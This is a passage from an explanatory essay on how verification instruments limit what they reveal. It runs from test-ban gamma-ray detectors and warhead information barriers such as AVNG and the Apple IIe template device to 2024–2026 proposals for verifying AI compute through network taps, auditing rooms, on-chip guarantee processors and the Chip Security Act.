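The Livermore paper described two ways to restrict a measurement. The instrument could acquire and analyse the whole spectrum but report only part of it, or it could discard the irrelevant part before analysis. Engineers have since built examples of both and proposed a compromise between them.

Osiris uses the first method. Three US national laboratories developed it from the software of an instrument for chemical weapons inspections, which could already hide gamma-ray spectra from its users. The software searches the whole spectrum for peaks, measures their size and identifies the radionuclides. It then displays a bar for each of the 17 radionuclides and for three natural sources of background radiation, which let inspectors see that the detector is working. It updates the display every ten seconds.

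Osiris hides the rest of the spectrum but saves it to the laptop's disk. In 2015 the detector also had a small computer on top that could display full spectra and store them on a removable card. Caffrey and colleagues planned to remove that computer and encrypt the files. Encryption would protect the host only if the inspectors could not obtain the key, and the inspectors would want some assurance that the host had not altered files they could not read. Such a filter is a simple information barrier, a safeguard that engineers have developed much further for measurements on warheads.

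The second example is CHAOS, a British system for analysing samples at the inspectors' base. *CHAOS during an OSI* (Britton, 2019) states that the system's restricted mode measures only the 17 radionuclides and records "zero information" about others. CHAOS has two detectors, and part of its analysis looks for gamma rays that reach both at the same moment. Some radionuclides emit gamma rays in such pairs, so they are easier to distinguish from the background.

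In *Method for Applying Measurement Restrictions to a High-Purity Germanium Detector* (2017), Ofer Aviv of Israel's Soreq Nuclear Research Center proposed the compromise of deleting parts of the spectrum and giving inspectors the rest to analyse by standard methods.

| System | What it keeps | What inspectors see |
|---|---|---|
| Osiris | The whole spectrum | Bars and summary figures for the 17, plus natural background |
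| Aviv's method | A spectrum with parts deleted | The remaining parts |
| CHAOS in restricted mode | Data on the 17 only | Anything from detailed results to a yes/no light |

CHAOS seems the safest of the three for a host, since nobody can later recover data that the machine never stored. But every gamma ray that hits a detector produces a signal, whatever its source, and CHAOS holds individual events in temporary memory while it sorts them, so the host has to confirm that the machine erases this memory. The host also has to confirm the setting, because Britton describes the software as fully configurable and the same machine has an unrestricted mode. Like the minimum height for an Open Skies camera, the restriction limits what users may do with a more capable instrument.

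Aviv's method is probably the easiest for inspectors to trust because they see real data and can analyze it themselves. Osiris users have to accept the software's conclusions.

### Testing the restriction

An operator normally calibrates a gamma-ray detector by measuring a known source and matching the peaks on the screen to published energies. Osiris hides the spectrum from its operator, so its software has to do the matching as well. It measures a source such as europium-152 and tries different pairs of peaks as the source's lines at 122 and 1,408 kiloelectronvolts (keV). For each pair, it calculates a linear relation between position in the spectrum and energy, then counts how many of the source's other lines have a peak at the predicted position. It keeps the pair with the most matches.

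A small error in the energy calibration could lead to a false accusation. If the energy scale were 0.9 per cent too high, the software would misidentify caesium-137, at 661.7 keV, as iodine-132, at 667.7 keV. Caesium-137 has a half-life of 30 years and remains in the soil from old tests. Iodine-132 decays within hours, and the tellurium that produces it has a half-life of about three days, so finding iodine-132 would point to a nuclear explosion or a reactor leak within the past few weeks. In one trial calibration, the software's energies were all within 0.1 per cent of the correct values.

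Overlapping peaks need further rules. The strongest peak of rhodium-106 is at almost the same energy as a peak that appears in most spectra, so Osiris uses the second strongest. Iodine-132 has a peak close to this second one, so another rule stops the software from reporting rhodium when there is a lot of iodine. An analyst with the full spectrum could judge each case by eye, but engineers designing a restricted instrument have to foresee the problem, then write and test a rule for it.

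Warren and Milbrath (2017), in *Scenarios and Spectra Set for CTBT OSI Measurement Restriction Testing*, explain that restrictions have to work reliably across the wide range of situations an inspection might meet. Two national laboratories, Pacific Northwest and Lawrence Livermore, defined scenarios and created spectra to match, using real measurements where they could and computer simulations elsewhere. Four of the nine scenarios break the treaty:

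- a strong underground release with radioactive particles, measured weeks later
- a weak release with few particles, measured after one or two weeks
- a similar weak release, measured after one or two years
- a leak of gas alone, which leaves decay products on the ground

The other five do not indicate a banned test: debris from tests decades ago, reactor accidents like those at Fukushima and Chernobyl, and waste from fuel reprocessing and making medical or industrial isotopes.

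Caffrey and colleagues tested Osiris on 107 spectra, of which 100 were synthetic and seven came from irradiated reactor fuel. An expert analysed each spectrum without restrictions, and a program compared the expert's results with those from Osiris. Osiris found 98.1 per cent of the relevant radionuclides that the expert had found, and correctly left out 96.2 per cent of those the expert had not found. Their report's headline claim of 95 per cent or better is based on these figures.

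On this evidence, the filter rarely hides what inspectors need. An explosion usually leaves several of the 17 radionuclides, so missing one in fifty would seldom matter. False alarms are more troubling, because Osiris reported 3.8 per cent of the radionuclides that the expert considered absent. If such errors were independent and equally likely for all 17, Osiris would falsely report at least one relevant radionuclide in 48 per cent of measurements of clean ground (1 − 0.962¹⁷). The real figure is probably lower, because errors are likely to cluster in complicated spectra, but inspectors who see only bars would struggle to tell which ones to doubt.

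The expert's analysis was also not a fully independent check, because the expert's program and Osiris use the same methods to find and measure peaks and can make the same mistakes. In one spectrum, from fuel that had cooled for 24 months, both attributed a small peak to barium-140, and the comparison counted this as a correct identification. Barium-140 has a half-life of 12.8 days, so practically none would have been left after 57 half-lives. The Osiris display might not have shown barium in this case, because the barium bar depends on a different peak. The tests also used calibration files from the expert's analysis, so they did not check the automatic calibration.

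These tests measured what Osiris could find, but not whether it reliably hides everything else. The team planned to test that in field trials in 2016 and 2017 by placing uranium-235 and plutonium-239 near the detector and comparing the results with and without them. Britton's summary of CHAOS gives no identification rates, so the evidence does not show whether an instrument that keeps less data also finds less.

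### The equipment in 2025 and 2026

Nadalut, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Radionuclide Techniques readiness to support the On-Site Inspection Team Functionality*, report that field exercises and training in 2024 confirmed that the commission's general radiation equipment was ready for use, after upgrades and a review of ageing parts. This equipment included the high-resolution detectors, the kind that most needs measurement restriction. In CTBTO's annual report, the account of the year's radiation work covers the gamma-ray imagers, the argon prototype and a field laboratory, but does not mention restricted modes.

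The next large test was a full practice inspection planned for 2026. Sri Lanka withdrew as host in February 2025, and Namibia confirmed in November that it would take over. The secretariat kept one version of the draft inspection manual unchanged so that trainees could prepare for the exercise while governments continued to negotiate the text. In the previous exercise of this kind, held in Jordan in 2014, inspectors used the Osiris detector before its filtering software was ready.

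## Warhead measuring devices that answer yes or no, 1996 to 2019

Test-ban inspectors measure soil, where only some of the radiation could reveal a secret. When inspectors measure a warhead, or plutonium taken from one, almost all the data are secret, because the gamma rays and neutrons depend on the amount and arrangement of material in the weapon.

The United States and Russia ran into this problem in 1994, when they agreed to inspect each other's plutonium from dismantled weapons. Their experts met in Moscow and decided to check that the plutonium was weapons-grade, that its mass exceeded a threshold, and that it had the right shape. *Technology R&D for Arms Control* (2001), a review by the US Energy Department's Office of Nonproliferation Research and Engineering, reports that the experts ignored the secrecy of some of these measurements because they expected a separate agreement to let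 the two countries exchange secret data. Talks on that agreement collapsed in 1996, and the inspections never began.

In September 1996 the United States, Russia and the IAEA started the Trilateral Initiative so that the agency could monitor material from weapons programmes while it was still in classified form. Shea's *The Trilateral Initiative* dates the effort to 1996–2002. The two governments could not share weapon data with the agency, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear-weapon states to pass such information to other states. The experts therefore turned to the *information barrier*, hardware and software that take a sensitive measurement but release only an agreed result.

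### From the detector to the light

The three parties' experts wrote a specification for a device called AVNG, described in *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001). The operator places a closed container in the device, where two instruments measure it. A germanium detector records gamma-ray energies, which show whether plutonium is present and, if so, its ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239. The second instrument counts neutrons. Plutonium-240 nuclei sometimes split on their own and release several neutrons almost at once, so the number of neutrons arriving in groups indicates how much plutonium-240 there is.

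The device needs both readings to work out the total mass. If m is the mass of plutonium-240 and r is its ratio to plutonium-239, then, leaving out the rarer isotopes, the total is

M = m(1 + 1/r)

With 120 grams of plutonium-240 and a ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 of 0.06, the total plutonium mass is 2,120 grams. If the ratio were 0.10, the total would be only 1,320 grams. Because the total depends on both measurements, the device has to hold secret results from both instruments briefly while it combines them.

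Computers in a shielded cabinet then compare each result with its agreed threshold. The outcome leaves the cabinet through a data barrier, which passes only permitted signals and only in one direction. On the panel outside, a green light means the item passed a test and a red light means it failed.

The specification allows secret data only in memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. The device stores its programs in chips that cannot be rewritten, and it has no disks. If someone opens the cabinet during a secret measurement, a "security watchdog" cuts the power, which erases the data. The operator has a few switches and no keyboard.

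Inspectors who see only lights can't tell whether a green light reflects the measurement. The specification therefore includes an open mode, in which they can measure unclassified plutonium and see all the data. The watchdog connects to the measuring circuits only through the power supply, so those circuits should behave the same way in both modes.

The designers removed everything they considered unnecessary, including the displays that help inspectors find faults in ordinary IAEA instruments. The first two American prototypes developed intermittent faults that occurred only in secure mode, when no diagnostic information was available, and the engineers lost a lot of time looking for the causes. Langner and colleagues suggested giving the host a private display of error codes. The display might need its own data barrier to assure inspectors that the host was not tampering with the device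 while reading the codes.

### Three attributes, then six

In this field, an *attribute* is a property that a device checks against a threshold. The Trilateral Initiative chose three for plutonium: its presence, a ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 below 0.1, and a mass above a threshold still to be agreed. The three did not include shape, which was on the earlier list.

A related American project soon added to the list of attributes. The United States was helping Russia build a store at Mayak for material from dismantled weapons, and wanted confidence that the plutonium going into it came from weapons. On 16 August 2000, American scientists showed Russian officials a device at Los Alamos that checked six attributes. *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration (FMTTD)* lists them as the original three plus age, symmetry and absence of oxide.

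| Attribute | What it was meant to exclude | Equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium present | Other materials | Germanium detector |
| Isotope ratio below 0.1 | Plutonium typical of power reactors | Same detector |
| Mass above 500 grams | Small samples | Neutron counter, with the isotope ratio |
| Made before 1997 | Newly produced plutonium | First germanium detector, using another range of energies |
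| Symmetry | Scrap and loose pieces | Neutron counter with eight separate banks of detectors |
| Absence of oxide | Plutonium powder | Neutron counter and a second germanium detector |

Without the age test, a host could have kept its weapon plutonium and stored newly made plutonium instead. The cut-off was the start of 1997 because a separate agreement already covered plutonium produced after that date. The device estimated age from the americium-241 that forms as plutonium-241 decays. Freshly purified plutonium contains none, so the amount present shows how long ago someone last purified it.

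The symmetry test was meant to detect material that had the right composition but was not an intact weapon part. The device compared the neutron counts from the eight banks around the container and failed the item if any bank differed from the average by more than 15 per cent. Johnson (2000), in *Attributes and Thresholds in Measurements for Transparency Initiatives*, gives the example of plutonium from a planned American plant for dismantling weapon parts. This plutonium would be old, weapons-grade and plentiful, and might still be metal, so only a test of its configuration would distinguish it from an intact part.

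Oxide was the hardest of the three. Weapon parts are metal, but no radiation measurement directly proves that a piece of plutonium of unknown shape is metal, so the engineers looked for two signs of oxide: extra neutrons, which appear when alpha particles from plutonium hit oxygen, and a gamma ray at 871 keV. Neither sign was reliable, because other light elements also produce extra neutrons, and research for the demonstration showed that nitrogen trapped in the powder can also produce the gamma ray. The team had to set its thresholds by measuring samples. The device reported oxide only if it found both signs, so a host that could suppress one of them might have passed off oxide powder as metal.

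The team also considered a test for gallium, which weapon makers add to plutonium metal to stabilise it. They measured pieces known to contain gallium, found no clear sign of it with their detectors, and dropped the idea.

Russia's definition of weapons-grade plutonium was secret, so the Americans set the threshold at a ratio of 0.1 without referring to it. Johnson puts the ratio for reactor-grade plutonium at about 0.25, so this threshold left room for an error of perhaps 10 per cent in a short measurement. A threshold closer to the true value for weapon plutonium would have required longer counting and told each country's inspectors more about the other's plutonium.

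The device showed the correct lights for every item, including the plutonium core of a nuclear weapon. But the longer list of attributes was a proposal for one storage site, and the AVNG device that Russia later built measured only three. The number of attributes the inspecting party wanted depended largely on the purpose of the agreement. According to the Energy Department review, a deal to buy diluted uranium from Russian weapons needed essentially one attribute, the uranium's enrichment before dilution, while the Mayak talks needed a highly complex set because the material might arrive in a shape that was no longer secret.

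### What the host and the inspectors added to AVNG

Under the 1990 test-ban protocol, visitors brought their own equipment in duplicate. For warhead measurements, however, the American and Russian authorities responsible for protecting secrets each insisted that the host supply the device. The Russian weapons laboratory at Sarov therefore built AVNG under a contract with the American laboratories, and the Americans had to authenticate it.

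Razinkov, Kondratov and colleagues show in *The Design and Implementation of the AVNG Measurement System* how much equipment the three yes-or-no answers required. Everything except the operator's panel stood in a shielded room with separate compartments for the detectors and the electronics. The neutron counter had 164 helium-filled tubes, each a metre long. The engineers built a hydraulic loader to move the containers horizontally through doors in the counter's side. The first version of the electronics was unreliable because more than a hundred signal lines ran to the computers, so the engineers replaced it with commercial control modules.

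Several of the other parts came from a chain of demands by the two sides. The inspectors needed the open mode to test the device, and the host then needed to ensure that nobody could switch to it with a secret item inside. The host's engineers cut two grooves in the containers for non-secret plutonium and fitted a duplicate set of optical sensors to detect them. Without the grooves, the device could not enter open mode. But a dishonest host could have used the sensor signals to make the device measure correctly only when it held a test source. A second computer was added to prevent this. According to Thron, MacArthur and colleagues, in *AVNG Authentication Features*, the control computer received the sensor signals, the measurement computer did not, and no information could pass from the control computer to the measurement computer.

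Each of these additions had a good reason, but none measured anything new about plutonium. The inspectors still had to confirm that the link between the computers carried data in only one direction. They may have found the commercial modules easier to recognise than custom circuits, as Thron and colleagues argue, but the modules also came with their own standard software.

Luke (2010), in *AVNG as a Test Case for Cooperative Design*, points out that a device also has to satisfy the host's safety, health, environmental and security rules for its buildings, which generally have nothing to do with the agreement the device is meant to check. Luke thought the project benefited from having a narrow problem, with three attributes and an information barrier that both sides took for granted. Even so, it took much too long. The experts began discussing the device in December 1997, and the Russians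 demonstrated it in June 2009. Staff turnover, budgets and policymakers caused some of the delay.

### Three days at Sarov

The American observers at the demonstration stayed in a conference room elsewhere on the site and never entered the room where the device stood. They followed the work by telephone in the mornings and watched a video of it in the afternoons. To check that the video was genuine, they handed over an unpredictable object each morning, such as an airline baggage tag, and looked for it in the video. They also telephoned to ask the operators to smile and wave at the camera.

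Kondratov, Livke and colleagues report in *AVNG System Demonstration* that the device gave the correct pattern of lights every time. The test items included a kilogram of weapons-grade plutonium, which failed only the 2-kilogram mass test, and 3.5 kilograms of similar material, which passed all three tests. A kilogram of plutonium with a ratio of 0.25 failed both the mass and ratio tests. The operators also measured an "imitator" that emitted neutrons and gamma rays but contained no plutonium.

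They then tried to disturb the device by opening the door to the electronics during a secure measurement, opening the neutron counter during another run, pressing the emergency stop and switching off the main circuit breaker. Each time, the computers shut down in an orderly way and the power went off. At the Americans' request, they tried to calibrate the device with an empty container, which it correctly blocked.

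The trial tested the interlocks well but the measurements less well. The operators made only one plutonium measurement in secure mode, using a known source after filling in a groove on its container to imitate a secret item. They had also prepared a 2-kilogram source with a ratio of 0.10, almost exactly on both thresholds, but Kondratov and colleagues do not describe measuring it. Measuring that source would have shown how often the device gave the wrong answer in a close case.

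### The UK–Norway Initiative

Britain and Norway began working on the same problem in 2007. Norway has no nuclear weapons, so the partners could not discuss weapon data at any stage. They designed their device to check for weapons-grade plutonium from the isotope ratio alone. They first tried two jointly designed prototypes during an exercise at a mock dismantlement site in Norway in June 2009, according to a UK government paper (2010). The early versions used substitutes for plutonium.

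*The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2015) describes the later tests. In the autumn of 2012 the team measured plutonium samples of a few hundred grams at the Dounreay nuclear site in Scotland. They then changed the device to improve its accuracy, and in 2014 tested the new analysis on internationally recognised plutonium standards. They also wrote the software in both Ada and assembly code, which is closer to the processor's own instructions, to find out which version was easier to authenticate.

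By 2015 the device could confirm weapons-grade plutonium in a laboratory, but the partners still called it a research tool and expected real inspections to be challenging. An exercise at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment in December 2010 had shown one reason. The Norwegian inspectors were planning how to use a radiation detector in a storage building, but the hosts would not give them the building's plans or discuss how the containers were made. The inspectors could not rule out that something in the building or container could cause a false reading, so they could not find a suitable way to use the detector. Fire and explosives rules also cut their time in the building and made it harder for them to talk to one another.

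Norway and the United Kingdom concluded that every party must be satisfied that a device performs the tasks in the agreed procedures "and nothing else". In treaty equipment terms, this calls for a closed list. They also concluded that a device designed without a particular treaty and building in mind may not be usable when it is needed. The host's domestic regulators might also have to approve changes to working procedures, which could take a long time.

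### Fewer detectors, or one comparison

Sandia National Laboratories tried to do more with less equipment. It developed the Trusted Radiation Attribute Demonstration System (TRADS) in the 1999 fiscal year for a possible START III treaty and tested it that year at Pantex, the American weapons assembly plant, according to Sandia's *Trusted Radiation Attribute Demonstration System (TRADS) and Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS)* (2007). TRADS used a single germanium detector and estimated a minimum mass of plutonium-239 from gamma rays rather than neutron counts. The measurement took ten minutes from a metre away. TRADS could also look for highly enriched uranium, but only indirectly, through gamma rays associated with uranium-232, an impurity that is almost always present.

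Sandia's other system, TRIS, replaced the list of attributes with one comparison. Its operators measured a reference warhead and stored the result, called a *template*. The device then checked whether later warheads of the same type matched it. This could take minutes instead of hours and needed only a sodium iodide detector, which is cheaper than a germanium detector but distinguishes gamma-ray energies less sharply. However, the template is secret, so the device must store secret data between inspections, which an attribute device like AVNG does not need to do. Inspectors also need a reason to believe that the reference warhead is real, such as having chosen it at random from a deployed missile.

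### A computer from the early 1980s

Moritz Kütt of the University of Hamburg and Alexander Glaser of Princeton thought these devices were still too complicated. The Los Alamos device had used five computers, and an American successor ran Windows XP. Kütt and Glaser built a template device around an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s, and described it in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (2019). The computer's 6502 processor, designed in the 1970s, has 4,237 transistors, while a modern processor has billions. Enthusiasts had already photographed the chip and worked out its complete circuit.

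They connected the computer to a sodium iodide detector with two expansion cards of their own design. One card supplied the detector's high voltage, and the other turned each pulse from the detector into one of 256 energy values. To calibrate the detector, they surrounded it with pieces of welding rod containing thorium, which produces a gamma-ray peak at a known energy. The program took up about 4,000 bytes and needed less than 1,500 more for its data.

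After recording 262,144 gamma rays, which takes two or three minutes at the expected rate, the program sorts them into twelve broad energy bins. It then compares the count in each bin, M, with the template's count, T:

χ² = Σ (M − T)² / T

If the template has 10,000 counts in a bin and the new item has 10,300, that bin adds 9 to the total. Random variation alone would add about 1 per bin, so a matching item should score around 12. Kütt and Glaser set the pass mark at 100 for their tests and said that real parties would have to negotiate it.

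The tests used a cobalt-60 source as the genuine item and the same source with a little caesium-137 added as the false one, and measured each 150 times. The scores fell into two clearly separate groups, which showed that the old computer could tell the two items apart. But the false item had an extra peak, and a host trying to cheat would presumably choose a closer match. The tests also used no plutonium or uranium.

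Their first argument for old chips is that a slow processor with little memory leaves hardly any room for a hidden program. Their second, more original argument is that a saboteur would have had to tamper with the processor decades before anyone designed the device that now uses it. A chip made for home computers in 1982 was almost certainly not designed to deceive warhead inspectors, whereas they have good reason to suspect a chip that the host ordered last year for the inspections.

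This reasoning applies only to chips that really are old. The 6502 is still in production, so supply need not be a problem, but a newly made chip lacks the protection of age. A chip that looks old could be a modern copy in an old package. Kütt and Glaser planned to look for ways to confirm a chip's age, or to compare its circuit with the known design using X-ray microscopy. Both methods would require someone to examine the chips in every device. The two expansion cards were also new, and included a commercial high-voltage module that the designers chose mainly for safety. They said it could be replaced with separate parts that would be easier to inspect.

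The computer is also slow. It needs about 50 microseconds to process each gamma ray and misses any others that arrive in that time. That was fast enough for this test, but such a machine would probably have difficulty counting near-simultaneous neutrons, which AVNG did. To collect data for the tests, the prototype could also save complete gamma-ray spectra to a floppy disk, a function that no host would accept in a real inspection.

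*Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) describes an information barrier with no software or programmable chips, on the grounds that nobody can yet physically inspect every part of a modern digital chip. Its analogue circuit uses neutron flight times and measures only time windows that the parties have agreed in advance. In a template test, it distinguished with high confidence between highly enriched uranium and a depleted-uranium fake. The researchers suggest that a future version could finish sooner by taking several measurements at once, though its circuit would be more complex.

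## What AI verification designs ask hardware to do, 2024 to 2026

The warhead devices measured one object at a time, and AVNG still took more than eleven years from the first discussions to a demonstration. An AI data centre may hold thousands of chips that run day and night. The chips are mainly used for *training*, which adjusts a model's internal numbers, called weights, until it performs well, and *inference*, which runs the finished model to answer requests. An agreement might limit either one.

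By 2026 the proposed designs ranged from a device that does one calculation on network traffic to a processor that could enforce almost any rule governments agreed on. Most existed only on paper, so their lists of functions show what engineers intend, and nobody yet knows what two governments that distrust each other would accept.

### A tap that computes hashes

Of these designs, the network tap has the fewest functions. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a June 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes attaching taps to the cables that connect AI servers to the outside world. These cables carry users' requests and the model's answers as light in optical fibres. A splitter, which is little more than two glass fibres fused together, sends a copy of the light to the tap. The tap then computes a *hash* of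 each batch of data, a short number that is always the same for the same data. Nobody can practically recover the data from the hash or find different data that match it. The inspecting party receives the hashes, and the host keeps the data.

A hash reveals almost nothing by itself, but it stops the host from changing its records later. Inspectors can choose some hashes at random, even months afterwards, and require the host to feed the data behind them into a sealed auditing room inside the data centre. If the data don't match the hashes, the host has failed the check. If they match, machines in the room rerun the computation that supposedly produced the data and look for violations of the agreement.

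Suppose that a fraction p of the workloads break the rules, and that checking one of these always reveals the violation. If inspectors check n workloads at random, their chance of finding at least one violation is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If one workload in 100 breaks the rules, 300 checks give a 95 per cent chance of finding a violation. If one in 1,000 does, inspectors need 3,000 checks for the same chance. The number of checks does not depend on how much work the data centre does, so the method stays practical as data centres grow.

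The tap has no software to update. Its fixed circuits read the outer layers of each network packet, roughly the address on the envelope, and never interpret the contents. Cankaya leaves out timestamps because a tap rigged to leak data could hide it in their last digits. Instead, each side records when a hash arrives. The host gets a copy of everything the tap sends and can recompute the hashes from its own records. Host equipment also converts the tap's light signals to electrical ones and back before they leave the building, which removes anything hidden in the timing or wavelength of the light. Another splitter lets the inspecting party's equipment check that the host has not altered the message.

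In the AVNG project, the Americans had to authenticate a device that the Russians had built. Cankaya's design avoids this problem because the two sides never have to trust the same chip. Cankaya advises against trying to build a processor that two rivals both trust, because researchers have shown that a saboteur can alter a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon. This leaves the visible circuit unchanged and is almost impossible to find, even with an electron microscope. In Cankaya's design, both sides inspect only the parts that contain no logic, such as fibres, one-way links and enclosures. Each side brings its own hardware for everything else, and the two sets check each other. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues describe a tap of this kind in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) and expect a demonstration device to cost about as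 much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

### The auditing room's much longer list

The tap can do so little because machines in the auditing room rebuild files from raw traffic, rerun AI models and judge the results. The working paper's sample rules include a list of approved models and a ban on uses such as fraud and covert influence campaigns. Enforcing a ban on fraud requires interpreting what a conversation is about, so Cankaya suggests using AI "inspector agents". The room should also accept new programs at any time, without new hardware.

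The list of what can be checked in the auditing room is therefore open-ended. Inspectors also have unusually detailed material to work with, because the taps commit the host to enough data to identify every run of a model. Cankaya chose this level of detail because inspectors could in principle use it to check any rule. They could also reanalyze old records with newer software, a problem that CargoScan's tapes had raised too.

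Several safeguards limit what a new program could do. The plaintext never leaves the host's building. At least three sets of machines process the same inputs, one trusted by the host, one by the inspecting party and one by a third party. The room releases a result only if all the sets produce the same output, and by default that result contains only the list of hashes that passed. A small secure computer can also check that both governments have signed a program before the larger machines run it, which would give the host a veto like the one in START's "other equipment, as agreed" wording.

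Some information can still escape. If the inspecting party's machine deliberately gives a wrong answer, the room releases nothing, and that lack of output can carry one bit of information. Cankaya proposes that the parties agree on a limit for such faults and investigate if it is exceeded. Leaks matter more in the auditing room than at the servers, because the inspecting party's machines there handle model weights and customer data, and even a few bits could be important. However, the room might contain only three racks of equipment, so guards can watch it far more closely than a whole data centre.

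A host could try to bypass the tap by sending data out by radio, sound or the power lines, so the design also adds sensors, filters and possibly jammers. Cameras or guards have to watch the wiring. In an optional "memory challenge" to test whether a server is hiding data, inspectors would fill its memory with random numbers, ask for some of them back and time the reply. A server reads its own memory in about 100 nanoseconds, while fetching data from another machine takes ten or twenty times as long, so a slow reply suggests that the host has stored the numbers elsewhere to keep some memory free. Each addition closes a way around the tap, much as Wiesner's inspectors in 1962 would have closed ways around a tamper-proof seismometer. The taps also can't reveal a data centre that inspectors don't know exists.

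The division of work still benefits the host. A new program in the auditing room can read only sampled data, and its results can leave the room only in the agreed form. It cannot change what the tap collects, and nothing in the system can switch off the host's chips.

### A processor that can say no

Of the designs covered here, the *flexible hardware-enabled guarantee*, or flexHEG, requires the most functions from its hardware. Petrie and colleagues proposed the design, which Ansari (2026) describes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey of 20 mechanisms. A "guarantee processor" sits with the AI chip inside a tamper-proof enclosure and monitors all instructions and data going in or out. Because its rules are software, governments could change them after the chips were installed. If someone opens the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys and may blow tiny fuses that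 permanently disable the chip.

The guarantee processor could count computation, record which data a developer used for training, and check a model's properties and training methods. It could also verify the conditions under which a model runs and show that certain operations did not happen. Other versions would confirm the chip's location, require a licence to operate, and disable the chip. These eight functions form 28 pairs that might interact, and a later rule could add a ninth without changing the hardware.

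A malicious tap might lose evidence or leak secrets, but a malicious guarantee processor might also stop the data centre from working, so the host has a much stronger reason to examine it. Ansari reports that Petrie and colleagues are confident that some variant is feasible, but early versions may have to compromise on security and the rules they support. Nobody had published how much the AI chip would slow down if all its traffic had to pass through another processor.

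Engineers could also count computation in two simpler ways. One is to scatter thousands of small security blocks across the AI chip. In the published design, each block has fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use fewer than 400 million, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion on Nvidia's H100 chip. Ansari suspects that 40,000 is too few once designers add protection against electrical attacks. The other way is to use the H100's existing performance counters. This would be cheapest, but Nvidia designed the counters for debugging, and an operator can access them through the chip's firmware.

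An inspecting party can also spread the work over more, simpler instruments. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) does this with six layers of verification. It includes cameras that show whether anyone has tampered with chips or monitoring equipment, and checks of a building against its plans, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants, to make sure it has no hidden rooms. Suppliers' records and whistleblowers could reveal undeclared data centres. A camera guarding a tap doesn't need to process anything about AI, so it needs few functions even though the whole arrangement is large. The drawback is that people need more access, which Coe and Vaynman identify as a reason why states refuse monitoring.

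### Who wants each function

Ansari sorts the 20 mechanisms into seven for monitoring, six for verification and seven for enforcement. Some, such as export controls and inspections of buildings, need no new function in the chip. The table covers five that might go into hardware, along with the updates that could change them.

| Function | Who has a reason to want it | What it verifies | What it adds to the trusted computing base |
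|---|---|---|---|
| Metering | Parties to a limit on training | How much computation a chip has done | A protected counter and a way to combine counts from many chips |
| Location | Governments that control chip exports | That a chip is not somewhere forbidden | A secret key, firmware that answers signals, and trusted servers |
| Workload classification | Regulators and treaty inspectors | Whether a job is training or something else | Measurements of power, network and chip use, and the classifier |
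| Licensing | Governments that want to approve large runs | That someone authorised the work | A signature checker, a usage allowance and the issuer's keys |
| Remote disabling | Exporting governments and treaty enforcers | Nothing | Circuits that stop the chip, and everyone who can trigger them |
| Updates | Designers who expect rules to change or flaws to appear | Nothing | A program loader, signing keys and every program it later accepts |

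Verifying location is the easiest of these to achieve soon. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with its secret key and sends it back. Signals cannot travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres from the server. A host can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but cannot make it seem closer. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers would be enough and that the system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run over several years.

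A chip that can prove its location already has a secret key, firmware that signs messages and a connection to an outside authority, which are many of the parts it needs for other functions. One proposal, called region locking, would turn the location check into an off-switch by disabling the chip if it cannot verify its location. A treaty could permit only the location check, but the parts that could support other functions would still be in the chip.

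Workload classifiers work well when nobody is trying to fool them. Ansari reports 95 per cent accuracy at recognising AI training across ten types of model, based on measurements such as power consumption and network traffic. Nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against operators who disguise their work. Even with honest operators, if one job in 100 is training and the classifier is right 95 per cent of the time about both kinds of job, about five in six of its alarms will be false. Inspectors would want more data to tell which alarms were real, so they would soon need another instrument alongside the classifier.

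In the off-switch designs, a licence adds to an allowance that the chip uses up as it runs. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops or slows down; in one scheme, its performance falls to 1 per cent of normal. Whoever issues licences can therefore disable chips by withholding new ones.

The best argument for remote disabling is speed, since an off-switch could stop a banned training run partway through. Daley points out that if monitors discover the run only after the developer has finished and copied the model, the discovery comes too late to serve as a warning. The objection is that a foreign government could use the same switch in a trade dispute or a war. The IAEA can't shut down a reactor remotely, and the states that accept its inspectors might never have agreed to that. Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring all or most of a group of governments to approve certain operations. Ansari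 thinks this might help, but notes that nobody has worked out the design in detail.

### The US Chip Security Act

The United States may soon require a location check under the Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025 to stop smugglers from taking advanced AI chips to China. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the draft provides for tracking chips by inspecting facilities, collecting statements from companies, or having the chips answer location signals.

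The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. That November, Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia staff had told him privately that the company could do the tracking. The staff never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March. The bill has the narrow purpose of allowing "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted". But its definition of a mechanism covers software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, and the word "including" before the list leaves it open to other means. The Commerce Department would choose the means, and could send people to count the chips, which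 would add nothing to the device, or require a signal from every chip.

Another phrase limits the mechanism to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the date the act becomes law. That would make it hard for officials to require a more ambitious technique later without new authority, although a more capable chip could still meet the requirement.

The bill calls for "periodic" audits by people, and Rehman objects that a company that knew when auditors were coming could move chips before they arrived. This favours electronic checks, which can be run at any hour, although surprise audits would also solve the problem. In mid-November 2026 Congress was considering adding the act and two other chip-security bills to its annual defence bill, and Rehman expected the final text in December.

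Unlike a party to an arms-control agreement, a foreign buyer under the act would have no part in writing the function list and no consultative commission in which to object to an addition. The buyer's main protection would be the option to buy a different chip.

### Rules that can change and devices that cannot

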